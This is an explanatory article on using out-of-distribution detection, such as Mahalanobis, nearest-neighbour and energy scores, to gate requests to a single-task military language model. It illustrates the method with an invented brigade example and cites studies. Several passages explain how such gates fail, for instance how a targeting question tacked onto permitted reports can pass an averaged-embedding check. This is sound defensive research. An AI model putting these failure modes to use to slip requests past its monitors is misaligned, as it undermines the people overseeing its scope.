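# Out-of-distribution detection as a mission-scope gate for language models

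## What is a mission-scope gate, and what does it have to decide?

A mission-scope gate checks requests sent to a language model that has one assigned job. It scores each request before the model answers, then passes it to the model, blocks it, or escalates it to a person. The score usually comes from out-of-distribution detection, a set of machine-learning methods for recognising inputs unlike the data used to build a system. Chatbot designers faced the same problem earlier. *Intent Recognition in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2022) credits Larson and colleagues with a 2019 method that set a threshold on a classifier's probability to catch questions the chatbot did not support. Military interest is newer, and most of the relevant measurements come from civilian tasks.

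### Why a specialised model still answers other requests

Developers usually build a military language model by fine-tuning a general one, which means continuing its training on examples of the intended work. This adds skill at that work and leaves most of the earlier abilities in place. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) studied the effect in synthetic settings where they could inspect a model's internals. They found that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities. It typically added a minimal transformation on top, which they called a wrapper, and a few further training steps on a related task could restore an ability that the wrapper had hidden.

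Newer military models have also retained general abilities. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, fine-tuned an open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. They compared it with the original on six general benchmarks, including tests of school science, arithmetic word problems and common misconceptions, and found no statistically significant loss except on the word problems at the lowest reasoning setting. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, trained an 8-billion-parameter defence model for research use. It averaged 64.69 on six general benchmarks, against 63.53 for Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same family and size, and solved 86% of a set of grade-school maths problems. Park and colleagues deliberately preserved general ability by mixing 939,000 general examples with 255,000 defence ones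 in the first stage of instruction training.

Most developers consider it a success when a model keeps its general ability, and FitzGerald and colleagues treat any loss of that ability as a regression to prevent. General ability is less welcome to a commander who wants a model to do only one job.

A benchmark of ability does not show whether a model will attempt requests outside its job. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) observed that models trained to refuse dangerous requests still answer irrelevant ones, such as when shopping bots give coding advice. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency by giving each model 21 different jobs in turn through a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that set out what the model should handle and what it must refuse. Each model was then asked 3,351 factual exam questions on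 unrelated subjects. In English, Llama-3.1 8B refused 25% of them, Llama-3.3 70B refused 70%, and Qwen-3 235B refused 99%. Size does not explain the spread, since Qwen-3 8B also refused 99%. These models had instructions but no task-specific fine-tuning, so the figures do not transfer directly to a fine-tuned military model. They do show that a developer has to measure the particular model, and cannot assume that it will stick to a clearly written job description.

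### Defense Llama

The best-known military example is Defense Llama, which the American company Scale AI released in November 2024. The company fine-tuned Llama 3, Meta's open model, on material that included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Defense Department policy. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) lists planning military or intelligence operations among the model's uses, and says it can be integrated into command-and-control platforms and decision-support systems. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*, some users in combatant commands already had access at the time.

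Scale AI's aim with Defense Llama was almost the opposite of a gate's purpose. Dan Tadross, then the company's head of federal delivery, told DefenseScoop that ordinary models kept refusing legitimate questions about warfare, even from approved users on classified networks, and that his team set out to minimise those refusals. In a demonstration, he asked which munition a planner should select to destroy a hardened structure near a civilian facility. Defense Llama gave a long answer about the target's hardness, distances and time constraints. A commercial model given the same question apologised and replied that it was outside its scope.

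Defense Llama has no obvious single successor. Scale AI's *Donovan*, the undated product page for the company's defence platform, still offers it as a ready-made model, while Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* uses the broader name "Defense LLM" for custom models built on Llama 3. The company has shifted its emphasis toward tools that let customers make their own models. Harris (2026), in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, describes a platform on which government staff can fine-tune, test and deploy models on classified networks. Other suppliers also fine-tune models for defence. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* describes EdgeRunner-Camo, a model announced in August 2026 that is tuned on Army data and designed to run without a network connection. The military also uses general models widely. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised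 to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon runs commercial frontier models from several vendors on classified and unclassified systems.

Defense Llama's remit is so broad that a gate around it would have little to exclude. A narrower, invented case shows the problem better. Suppose that an army brigade has a model fine-tuned to summarise its daily fuel and ammunition reports. The rules of the deployment permit summaries of these reports, including reports from an allied battalion attached to the brigade, and nothing else. Four requests arrive:

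- a staff officer asks for the ordinary daily summary;
- another asks for the same summary, but the reports come in the ally's format, with different headings, units and abbreviations;
- someone asks for a cooking recipe;
- someone asks of the same reports, "which enemy fuel convoy should be struck first?"

The recipe request breaks the rules and is far-OOD because it also differs from the task in subject and style. The convoy question breaks the rules far more seriously, but it is a near-boundary request because it shares the subject and much of the vocabulary of the permitted work.

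### What the gate computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the surrounding tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. A model with 32 layers that reads a 200-token request therefore produces 6,400 activations before it starts its answer, and each may hold several thousand numbers.

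A gate usually needs a more compact input, so its designer reduces the activations to an embedding, a single vector that represents the whole request. Two common choices are the average over all tokens and the activation of the last token, which in these models can contain information from every earlier token. For one of their classifiers, Yunis and colleagues averaged the activations within each layer, scaled each average to the same length and joined the results end to end. They left out the first token because its abnormally large activation would have distorted the average.

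At the top of the stack the model computes logits, one number for every token in its vocabulary, as raw scores for what should come next. To turn the logits *z* into probabilities, the model takes the exponential of each and divides by the sum:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*)

Some detectors work from embeddings or single activations and others from logits.

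Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. FitzGerald and colleagues and Park and colleagues both updated all of their models' weights. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less memory and computation. LoRA keeps a layer's original weight matrix *W* fixed, adds the product of two smaller matrices to get *W* + *BA*, up to a scaling factor, and trains only *B* and *A*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, which Yunis and colleagues used, *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many.

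The gate computes an alarm score for each request, which is higher when the request looks less like the task. It passes the request if the score is at or below a threshold. A gate that can also escalate has two thresholds, and sends requests that score between them to a person.

To set the threshold, the designer takes permitted requests that were not used to fit the detector, say 1,000 of them, and sorts their scores. A threshold at the 950th score lets 95% of them through. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no collection of forbidden requests, since nobody can list everything a user might wrongly ask. Lei and colleagues say they had to test on a sample of off-topic questions because the full range is too large to cover.

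Alternatives to such a gate include simpler measures, such as a system prompt, and training the model itself to refuse. Yunis and colleagues call both system prompts and separate relevance classifiers brittle and easy to circumvent. The attacks they cite mainly defeat a model's own instructions and safety training, so the criticism is better supported for prompts than for a separate check. Still, a separate check also takes the user's text as input, and its decisions can only be as good as its score.

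### Permission and resemblance

The brigade cares whether a request is in-scope, meaning that the deployment's rules permit it. That score measures whether the request is in-distribution, which depends on how closely it resembles the data on which the designer fitted the detector. The method works because the two often agree, but a request can be one without being the other.

| | Resembles the task data (in-distribution) | Does not resemble it (out-of-distribution) |
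|---|---|---|
| **Permitted (in-scope)** | Ordinary summary: the gate passes it, correctly | Summary in the ally's format: the gate blocks it, a false refusal |
| **Not permitted (out-of-scope)** | Convoy question: the gate passes it, a miss | Cooking recipe: the gate blocks it, correctly |

The table shows the outcomes to expect from a gate that measures resemblance well. Such a gate makes two errors even though its measurements are accurate. It blocks a permitted request because the ally's format is new, and it lets through the convoy question, which is about targeting, because the wording is much like everyday logistics traffic.

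Permission can also change while the text stays the same. In Scale AI's demonstration, the same munition question was out of scope for the commercial model and in scope for Defense Llama. If the allied battalion leaves the brigade tomorrow, its reports may fall outside the rules overnight, even though their statistical properties are the same. Someone has to decide such cases by reading the rules. When Lei and colleagues assembled their permitted questions, three annotators read each model's policy, judged every question against it, and kept only those on which all three agreed.

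Researchers blur the distinction by using the abbreviation OOD for both ideas. Lei and colleagues use it to mean "out-of-domain", or outside what the policy allows. Yunis and colleagues use it for kinds of requests absent from training, which is closer to the statistical sense. A high "OOD detection" figure may therefore measure how well a system enforces a policy or how well it detects novelty. Only policy enforcement matters to the brigade.

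### How to measure a gate

Researchers usually report two figures for a detector. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen out-of-scope request gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen in-scope one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The miss rate at 95% acceptance, which many papers call FPR95, is the share of out-of-scope requests that get through when the threshold accepts 95% of in-scope ones.

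Ten requests with invented scores show how the two differ. The five in-scope requests are four ordinary summaries, which score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the summary in the ally's format, which scores 8. The five out-of-scope requests are three targeting questions, which score 5, 6 and 7, and two recipes, which score 9 and 10.

The AUROC compares every out-of-scope request with every in-scope one, which makes 25 pairs. The two recipes each score above all five in-scope requests, giving 10 correct pairs. The three targeting questions each score above the four ordinary summaries but below the ally's-format request, giving 12 more. The AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88, which many readers would take to mean a fairly good detector.

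To measure the miss rate, the threshold must accept at least 95% of in-scope requests. Accepting four of the five would be only 80%, so it must accept all five, which means setting it at 8. All three targeting questions then pass, so the miss rate is three in five, or 60%.

The brigade could lower the threshold to 4. The gate would then catch all five forbidden requests but also refuse the allied summary. This choice does not affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, but it does change the errors that users face. The 95% level is a research convention and was not derived from what a headquarters can tolerate. At that level, a staff that sends 200 legitimate requests a day would meet about ten false refusals daily.

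A model's refusal rate on off-topic questions means little without its acceptance rate on the questions it should answer. In Lei and colleagues' tests, Mistral 24B refused 99.9% of the off-topic exam questions, slightly more than Qwen-3 235B, but it also refused 27% of the questions it should have answered, compared with 1% for the Qwen model.

Both figures depend heavily on which out-of-scope requests the tester includes. If the recipes are the only ones, the same ten scores give an AUROC of 1 and no misses. If the targeting questions are the only ones, the AUROC is 0.8 and the miss rate at 95% acceptance is 100%.

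## How do distance detectors measure how far a request lies from the task?

A distance detector gives a request a higher alarm score the farther its embedding lies from the embeddings of permitted requests. The detector only reads activations that the language model already computes, so the designer does not have to change the model. Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers, to catch pictures of things the classifier had never learned. The arithmetic works on any list of numbers, so the methods can also be used on text, though error rates measured on images do not apply there.

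### The procedure

For the brigade's summarising model, a designer would go through five steps:

1. Collect permitted requests, say 5,000, and set 1,000 of them aside.
2. Run the other 4,000 through the model and reduce each one's activations to an embedding.
3. Fit a summary of these embeddings. This may be their average, their average together with their spread, or simply a store of all 4,000.
4. When a new request arrives, extract its embedding in the same way and compute its distance from the summary.
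5. Compare the distance with a threshold, which the designer has set on the 1,000 requests kept aside.

The designer needs to set the threshold using separate requests because the summary fits the requests used to build it unusually well. In a store of examples, each of those requests would be its own nearest match, at distance zero. A threshold based on those distances would be too low, and the gate would refuse many permitted requests.

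*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a distance-based safety filter for software built on language models. The filter represents each prompt by the average of its token vectors at the second-to-last layer, and flags the prompt if it lies too far from both the mean for safe prompts and the mean for unsafe ones. Because the reference data include unsafe prompts, a flag indicates that a prompt is unfamiliar, not whether it is dangerous.

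### Cosine and nearest-neighbour distance

Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For a new embedding *h* and the centre *μ* of the permitted embeddings, it is

*d*<sub>cos</sub>(*h*, *μ*) = 1 − (*h* · *μ*) / (‖*h*‖ ‖*μ*‖)

Here *h* · *μ* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 units apart in ordinary distance, but their cosine distance is 0.

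Distance to the centre works well if the permitted requests form one compact group. The brigade's requests might form two groups, one for fuel and one for ammunition, with the centre in the empty space between them. A request near the centre would then look typical even though it resembled neither group. The designer can instead measure the distance to the nearest permitted example, the smallest *d*<sub>cos</sub>(*h*, *h<sub>i</sub>*) over all stored embeddings *h<sub>i</sub>*. But this makes the detector sensitive to single bad examples. If a recipe request were stored by mistake, other recipe requests would pass.

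A *k*-nearest-neighbour detector reduces this risk by using the *k*-th closest example. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, first divided each embedding by its length, *ĥ* = *h* / ‖*h*‖, and then took the score

*r<sub>k</sub>*(*h*) = ‖*ĥ* − *ĥ*<sub>(*k*)</sub>‖

where *ĥ*<sub>(*k*)</sub> is the *k*-th closest stored embedding. For vectors of length 1, the squared ordinary distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so both put the neighbours in the same order.

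The right *k* depends on how much data there is. Sun and colleagues used 50 with 50,000 training images and 1,000 with the roughly one million images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. When they kept only 1% of the ImageNet examples and cut *k* to 10, the miss rate at 95% acceptance changed only from 54.7% to 54.3%. Small groups of permitted requests also limit how large *k* can be. Suppose the brigade adds 20 summary requests in the ally's format to its store. With *k* = 5, a new request in that format can find five close neighbours and pass. With *k* = 50, its fiftieth neighbour must be an ordinary request, and the gate may still block it.

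### Mahalanobis distance

Embeddings of permitted requests usually vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by dividing each shift by how much the permitted data vary in that direction, while cosine distance does not.

Take embeddings of only two numbers. The permitted requests have their mean at (0, 0), with a variance of 9 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, and the two numbers vary independently. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (*x*, *y*) is then

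*D*²(*x*, *y*) = *x*² / 9 + *y*² / 0.25

The point (3, 0) has a squared distance *D*² of 9/9 = 1, and the point (0, 2) has 4/0.25 = 16. In ordinary distance, (3, 0) is farther, at 3 units against 2. But 3 units along the first axis is one standard deviation, and permitted requests often lie that far out, while 2 units along the second axis is four standard deviations. If permitted requests were normally distributed, 95% of them would have a *D*² below about 6, so a gate with that threshold would pass (3, 0) and block (0, 2).

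The numbers in a real embedding also vary together. A covariance matrix *S* holds the variance of each number on its diagonal and, everywhere else, a measure of how each pair moves together. Multiplying by its inverse, *S*<sup>−1</sup>, does the scaling for all directions at once. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this to trained image classifiers. They computed a mean for each class *c* and one covariance matrix that all classes share:

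*μ<sub>c</sub>* = (1/*N<sub>c</sub>*) Σ<sub>*i* in *c*</sub> *h<sub>i</sub>*

*S* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*c*</sub> Σ<sub>*i* in *c*</sub> (*h<sub>i</sub>* − *μ<sub>c</sub>*)(*h<sub>i</sub>* − *μ<sub>c</sub>*)<sup>T</sup>

*D*²(*h*) = min<sub>*c*</sub> (*h* − *μ<sub>c</sub>*)<sup>T</sup> *S*<sup>−1</sup> (*h* − *μ<sub>c</sub>*)

*N<sub>c</sub>* is the number of examples in class *c* and *N* the total. The alarm score is the distance to the closest class.

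To justify the shared matrix, Lee and colleagues noted that if every class forms a normally distributed cloud of the same shape, the class probabilities have the same form as those of an ordinary neural classifier. They reasoned that a trained classifier's embeddings might therefore form such clouds. Embeddings often don't fit this assumption, and Sun and colleagues rejected the normal distribution when they ran a statistical test on theirs. The distance can still rank inputs usefully when the assumption fails, but a designer should not calculate a threshold by assuming a normal distribution.

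In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on small photographs of ten kinds of object and tested the detector on pictures of house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the object photographs, the distance in the final layer alone caught 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for a score based on the classifier's highest probability. Combining the distances from several layers raised this to 91.5%. Slightly adjusting each image's pixels before scoring, without combining layers, raised it to 92.3%, and using both methods raised it to 96.4%. The pixel adjustment has no direct counterpart for text, but a designer can also combine layers in a language model.

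A model that writes summaries has no classes. The designer can then fit one mean *μ* and one covariance matrix *S*<sub>0</sub> to all the permitted requests:

*D*<sub>0</sub>²(*h*) = (*h* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> *S*<sub>0</sub><sup>−1</sup> (*h* − *μ*)

This version, used in the two-number example, is often called marginal Mahalanobis distance. (Subtracting it from the class-based distance gives relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant meant for requests near the boundary.) Like any distance to a single centre, marginal distance handles separate groups poorly. If fuel and ammunition requests lie far apart, *S*<sub>0</sub> counts the gap between them as ordinary variation, and a request in the gap scores low.

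Using classes makes the detector easier to update when permissions change. Lee and colleagues added new classes to a fitted image classifier by computing each new class's mean and updating the shared covariance, without retraining the network. When an allied battalion arrives, the brigade could add the ally's format as a class in the same way, then delete that class's mean when the battalion leaves.

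### How much data a covariance matrix needs

An activation in Llama-3 8B has 4,096 numbers, so its covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A thousand requests are too few to determine them all. After the mean is subtracted, the activations from those requests vary in at most 999 directions, so the measured variance is zero in at least 3,097 others. The matrix then has no inverse, because inverting it would require dividing by those zero variances.

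More requests help only gradually, because Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest variances, and those variances are the hardest to estimate. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) examined each direction's contribution in a range of image models. In one model, the low-variance directions contributed most to detection, so a designer cannot simply discard them as noise.

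A direction in which the data never varied would get infinite weight, so detectors usually add a small constant to every variance. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) adds 0.00001 to the variances of embeddings scaled to length 1. This gives such a direction a weight of 100,000, so the size of the constant matters.

A detector can also ignore the correlations and keep only one variance per number. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) does this to detect hidden backdoors and other misbehaviour. Its detector needs 4,096 means and 4,096 standard deviations for each layer of Llama-3 8B, and a modest set of requests is enough to estimate them. However, it cannot detect an unusual combination of individually normal numbers. A nearest-neighbour detector needs no covariance matrix, which makes it attractive when there are few permitted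 examples.

### The 2021 result on CLINC150

The best-known test of these methods on text uses CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to write the requests for *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. The 22,500 in-scope requests cover 150 intents, which are actions a user may want, such as transferring money or hearing a joke. Each intent has 100 requests for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. Another 1,200 requests match none of the intents, and 1,000 of those are for testing.

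Larson and colleagues wanted the out-of-scope requests to resemble the in-scope ones in style. "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" is in scope, while "create a contact labeled mom" is not. Experts had to check the requests because only about 69% of those that workers wrote specifically for the out-of-scope set fell outside the 150 intents. The best system in the original tests, which had trained on 250 out-of-scope examples, caught 66% of the out-of-scope requests.

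In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) did much better without any out-of-scope training examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer that encodes text but does not generate it, to sort requests into the 150 intents. They then compared two alarm scores on the same kind of model. One was Mahalanobis distance with class means. The other was maximum softmax probability, which flags a request when the classifier's top probability is low.

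Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 98.4 on a scale of 100, compared with 97.1 for the probability. At 95% acceptance, the miss rate fell from 12.5% to 7.3%, so about 73 of the 1,000 out-of-scope test requests would get through instead of 125.

The gain depended on the embeddings. With an older kind of network, Mahalanobis distance again had the higher AUROC, 95.2 against 94.1, but it missed more out-of-scope requests at 95% acceptance, 27.8% against 24.4%. Podolskiy and colleagues traced RoBERTa's advantage to fine-tuning, which had gathered each intent into a tight cluster, with the cluster centres almost at right angles to one another. The in-scope requests therefore varied mainly in about as many directions as there were intents. Out-of-scope requests stood out in the remaining directions, where Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive. Euclidean distance did far worse. Before fine-tuning,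 the same analysis hardly separated in-scope from out-of-scope requests.

The brigade could not rely on such clusters, because its model is trained to write summaries and nothing in that training rewards it for sorting requests into labelled groups.

Podolskiy and colleagues also examined the errors. Some were mistakes in the dataset, which labels "give me the weather forecast for today" as out of scope even though the assistant has a weather intent. Others were the detector's mistakes. For example, it accepted "read my friend's text message" as a request to send a text, though the assistant has an intent for sending texts and none for reading them. They called this the greatest challenge for the method, which arises when an assistant supports only one of two related actions. The brigade's convoy question has the same form, since it asks for a forbidden action on reports that the model is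 allowed to summarise.

*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) still includes CLINC150 among its three test sets. The requests in CLINC150 are single short sentences, so a good result on it is weak evidence that a detector will work on requests with several pages of reports attached.

### Which layer and which tokens

Later researchers have changed the embedding more than the distance formula. Podolskiy and colleagues represented each request with a single vector, RoBERTa's last-layer output for a special marker token. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) used the same distance formula but averaged the vectors over all tokens and over several layers. Each change improved detection on almost all benchmarks, and combining them improved it further.

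No single layer is best in every case. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) reports that a text classifier's final outputs are commonly used but often not the best choice. Combining the scores from all layers beat even the best single layer chosen using the correct answers. For language models that generate text, *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that the best layer for spotting false statements was in the middle of the stack, at a depth that varied widely between models and datasets. Spotting false statements is a different task from detecting out-of-scope requests, so the brigade's designer would have to compare layers on the brigade's own requests. That comparison needs some out-of-scope examples, and if they are all recipes, the designer will choose the layer that is best at recognising recipes.

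*AP-OOD* (2026) points out that two very different sequences can have the same average over their tokens. In one dimension, tokens at 1 and −1 average to 0, and so do two tokens at 0. A user might paste in a long, permitted request for a summary and add the convoy question at the end. If the question is 10 tokens out of 200, it will probably move the average only a little. *AP-OOD* replaces the plain average with attention pooling, which lets some tokens count for more than others.

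The designer can also score every token and keep the largest distance. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does this for models that control robots, with a separate distance for each token position. That suits a robot controller whose output always has the same number of positions. Text requests vary in length, and a longer one has more tokens that might score high by chance, so this kind of gate could refuse long requests too often.

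### The length of the embedding

Embeddings differ in length as well as direction, and length can distort Mahalanobis distance. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied an image model in which long embeddings got high alarm scores and short ones got low scores, whether or not the image belonged to the training classes. Unfamiliar images with short embeddings therefore passed the detector. Plain black or single-colour pictures often passed because they produce little activity in the network.

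Müller and Hein scaled every embedding to length 1 before computing the means and the covariance, and scaled each new embedding the same way. On one carefully cleaned test set, this cut one model's miss rate at 95% acceptance from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 image models and five test sets, the average miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and all but three models improved. Sun and colleagues had already found scaling critical for nearest-neighbour distance, where it lowered the miss rate by 61 percentage points.

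Scaling embeddings to length 1 is not always best. Janiak and colleagues divided each embedding *h* by its length raised to a power *β*, or *h* / ‖*h*‖<sup>*β*</sup>. Setting *β* = 0 leaves the embedding unchanged, and *β* = 1 scales it to length 1. The best value varied with the model and the data, and they developed a way to choose it from in-distribution examples alone.

These studies also conflict on which distance works better. On one ImageNet model, Sun and colleagues measured a miss rate of 54.7% for nearest neighbours and 87.4% for Mahalanobis distance. Across Müller and Hein's 44 models, however, nearest neighbours missed 48.9% on average, more than Mahalanobis distance did with or without scaling. The studies used different models and test sets, all with images. The brigade can use the results as a list of settings to try on its own requests, but they give no reason to prefer one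 distance in advance.

### When the score ranks requests wrongly

A high AUROC may come from something as simple as the length of the text. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested several scores on the activations of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. One score separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but among messages of similar length its AUROC fell to 0.530, close to guessing. The brigade's gate could fail in the same way. A recipe request is one line long, while a permitted request may include pages of reports, so a detector that measured little except length would do very well on recipes. It would probably miss a targeting question attached to the same reports, because the request would be of the usual length.

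Saghir also found cases in which distance ranked the groups in the wrong order. He summarised each text by nine numbers that describe how its activations change between layers, and fitted the reference on 200 to 250 ordinary texts. With hateful messages as the out-of-distribution group and lengths matched, distance from the reference had an AUROC of 0.444, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups reached 0.644 with the same nine numbers, so those numbers did contain some information that separates the groups.

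The hateful messages had a lower average squared distance than the ordinary ones because they were less scattered, even though their centre was farther away. A group's average squared distance is the squared distance of its centre plus a term for how widely its members scatter. Here, the difference in scatter was larger than the difference in the centres' squared distances.

The two-number example can reproduce this. The centre of the permitted requests is at distance zero, but scatter along each axis adds 1 to their average squared distance, making it 2. Suppose a group of forbidden requests is clustered tightly around (3, 0), where the squared distance is 1. If the permitted data are normally distributed, about 61% of permitted requests get a higher alarm score than these forbidden ones, so the AUROC is about 0.39.

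Such reversals are not typical. Saghir found another with ironic tweets, where a nearest-neighbour distance also failed, but five of ten earlier evaluations gave results clearly above chance and the other five were inconclusive. A designer can fit a distance detector using only permitted requests, but needs forbidden examples to check that it scores forbidden requests as farther from the task.

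## What can the model's own output scores say about scope?

An output score uses only the logits or probabilities that a model computes when it predicts text. Unlike a distance detector, it needs no stored summary of permitted requests, so the designer has nothing to fit and uses permitted requests only to set the threshold. The method relies on these numbers being different when the input is unfamiliar, for example because no answer gets a high probability. Researchers first developed such scores for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes.

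### Top probability and energy

A classifier with *K* classes gives a request *x* one logit *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) per class. Maximum softmax probability is the largest of the resulting probabilities:

MSP(*x*) = max<sub>*i*</sub> exp(*f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*)) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*f<sub>j</sub>*(*x*))

This is the score that Podolskiy and colleagues compared with Mahalanobis distance on CLINC150, and a low value raises the alarm.

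Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a three-class classifier gives one request the logits (8, 1, 0) and another the logits (2, −5, −6). Every logit of the second request is 6 lower, but the differences are the same, so the top probability is 0.999 for both. The lower logits may mean that the second request has few features of any class, but softmax discards that information.

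Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it:

*E*(*x*) = −*T* log Σ<sub>*i*</sub> exp(*f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) / *T*)

*T* is a temperature, usually set to 1. The log of the summed exponentials is 8.0 for the first request and 2.0 for the second, so their energies are −8.0 and −2.0. A request with higher energy is more likely to be out of scope, and a threshold of −5 would pass the first request and block the second. The equation log MSP = *f*<sub>max</sub> + *E* relates the two scores, where *f*<sub>max</sub> is the largest logit. The two terms almost cancel in both requests, so the top probability is close to 1 for each and can't be used to distinguish them.

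Liu, Owens and colleagues compared two images, one from the training classes and one of a house number. The top probabilities were nearly the same, at 1.0 and 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, using energy instead of top probability reduced the average share wrongly accepted from 51.0% to 33.0%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9 to 91.9 on a scale of 100, and it fell on two of the six sets.

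"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that energy tracks how common an input is in the training data, because training lowers the energy of the correct class. But the usual training loss is the negative log of the correct class's probability, which does not change if every logit shifts by the same amount. The two requests in the example would produce identical losses. Ordinary training does not directly fix the overall level of the logits, so a designer has to check that energy is lower for permitted requests.

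Results on text classifiers are mixed. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) reports that energy scores separated in-scope from out-of-scope requests better than softmax scores did on the same intent classifier, though some out-of-scope requests still passed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested several logit-based scores, including energy, on a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of in-distribution texts, a large majority of the out-of-distribution texts also passed.

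### From class labels to free text

The brigade's model writes summaries, so it has no fixed list of classes. If a designer treated the whole vocabulary as the list, the top probability would mostly measure how predictable the next word is. The word "with" is almost certain after "in accordance", whatever the subject. Many words could reasonably follow "the battalion has", so the top probability there can be low even in an ordinary summary.

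One way around this is to turn the task back into classification. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) had LLaMA models write the name of a class. They then used only the logits for the first token of each possible name, which for "positive" might be "posi". If two names began with the same token, they renamed one, for example replacing "position" with "location". Both formulas then work as before, although energy did much worse than the distance scores in their tests on untuned models.

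To use this method, the brigade would have to give its model an extra labelling task, such as sorting requests into "fuel" and "ammunition". The convoy question would probably fit "fuel" very well.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) kept the free-text output. They treated each generated token as a classification over the vocabulary and averaged the scores over the whole output. Their main test is close to the brigade's case. They fine-tuned a model to summarise BBC news articles, then gave it articles from other publishers and several kinds of informal text. The table shows the AUROC of scores computed on the model's summaries.

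| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Forum threads | Casual dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average top probability | 0.343 | 0.616 | 0.877 | 0.715 | 0.826 |
| Average energy | 0.460 | 0.592 | 0.960 | 0.899 | 0.981 |
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |

The energy score did well on the informal text, but on CNN and Daily Mail articles all three output scores did worse than guessing. Mahalanobis distance, computed from embeddings of the same summaries, still separated those articles well. All four scores come too late for a gate meant to act before the model answers, because the model has to write a summary first and the gate can then only withhold it.

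### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For an output of *n* tokens *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y<sub>n</sub>*, written in response to a request *x*, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*(*y<sub>t</sub>* | *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *x*))

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Before the model answers, a designer can also compute the perplexity of the request itself, from the probability of each of its tokens given the ones before.

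Perplexity is an unreliable scope score. Fine-tuning makes the task's text more predictable, but perplexity also depends on how common the wording is in general. A fluent, conventional sentence on an unrelated subject may therefore have lower perplexity than a permitted report full of unit names and abbreviations. In the test by Ren and colleagues, summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles had lower perplexity than summaries of the BBC articles the model was trained on. With an English–French translation model, perplexity had an AUROC below 0.5 on six of nine test sets, including 0.343 on text about information technology.

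Ren and colleagues also noticed that their summariser often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this is useless as a summary, but it can have low perplexity because each word is easy to predict from the ones before it.

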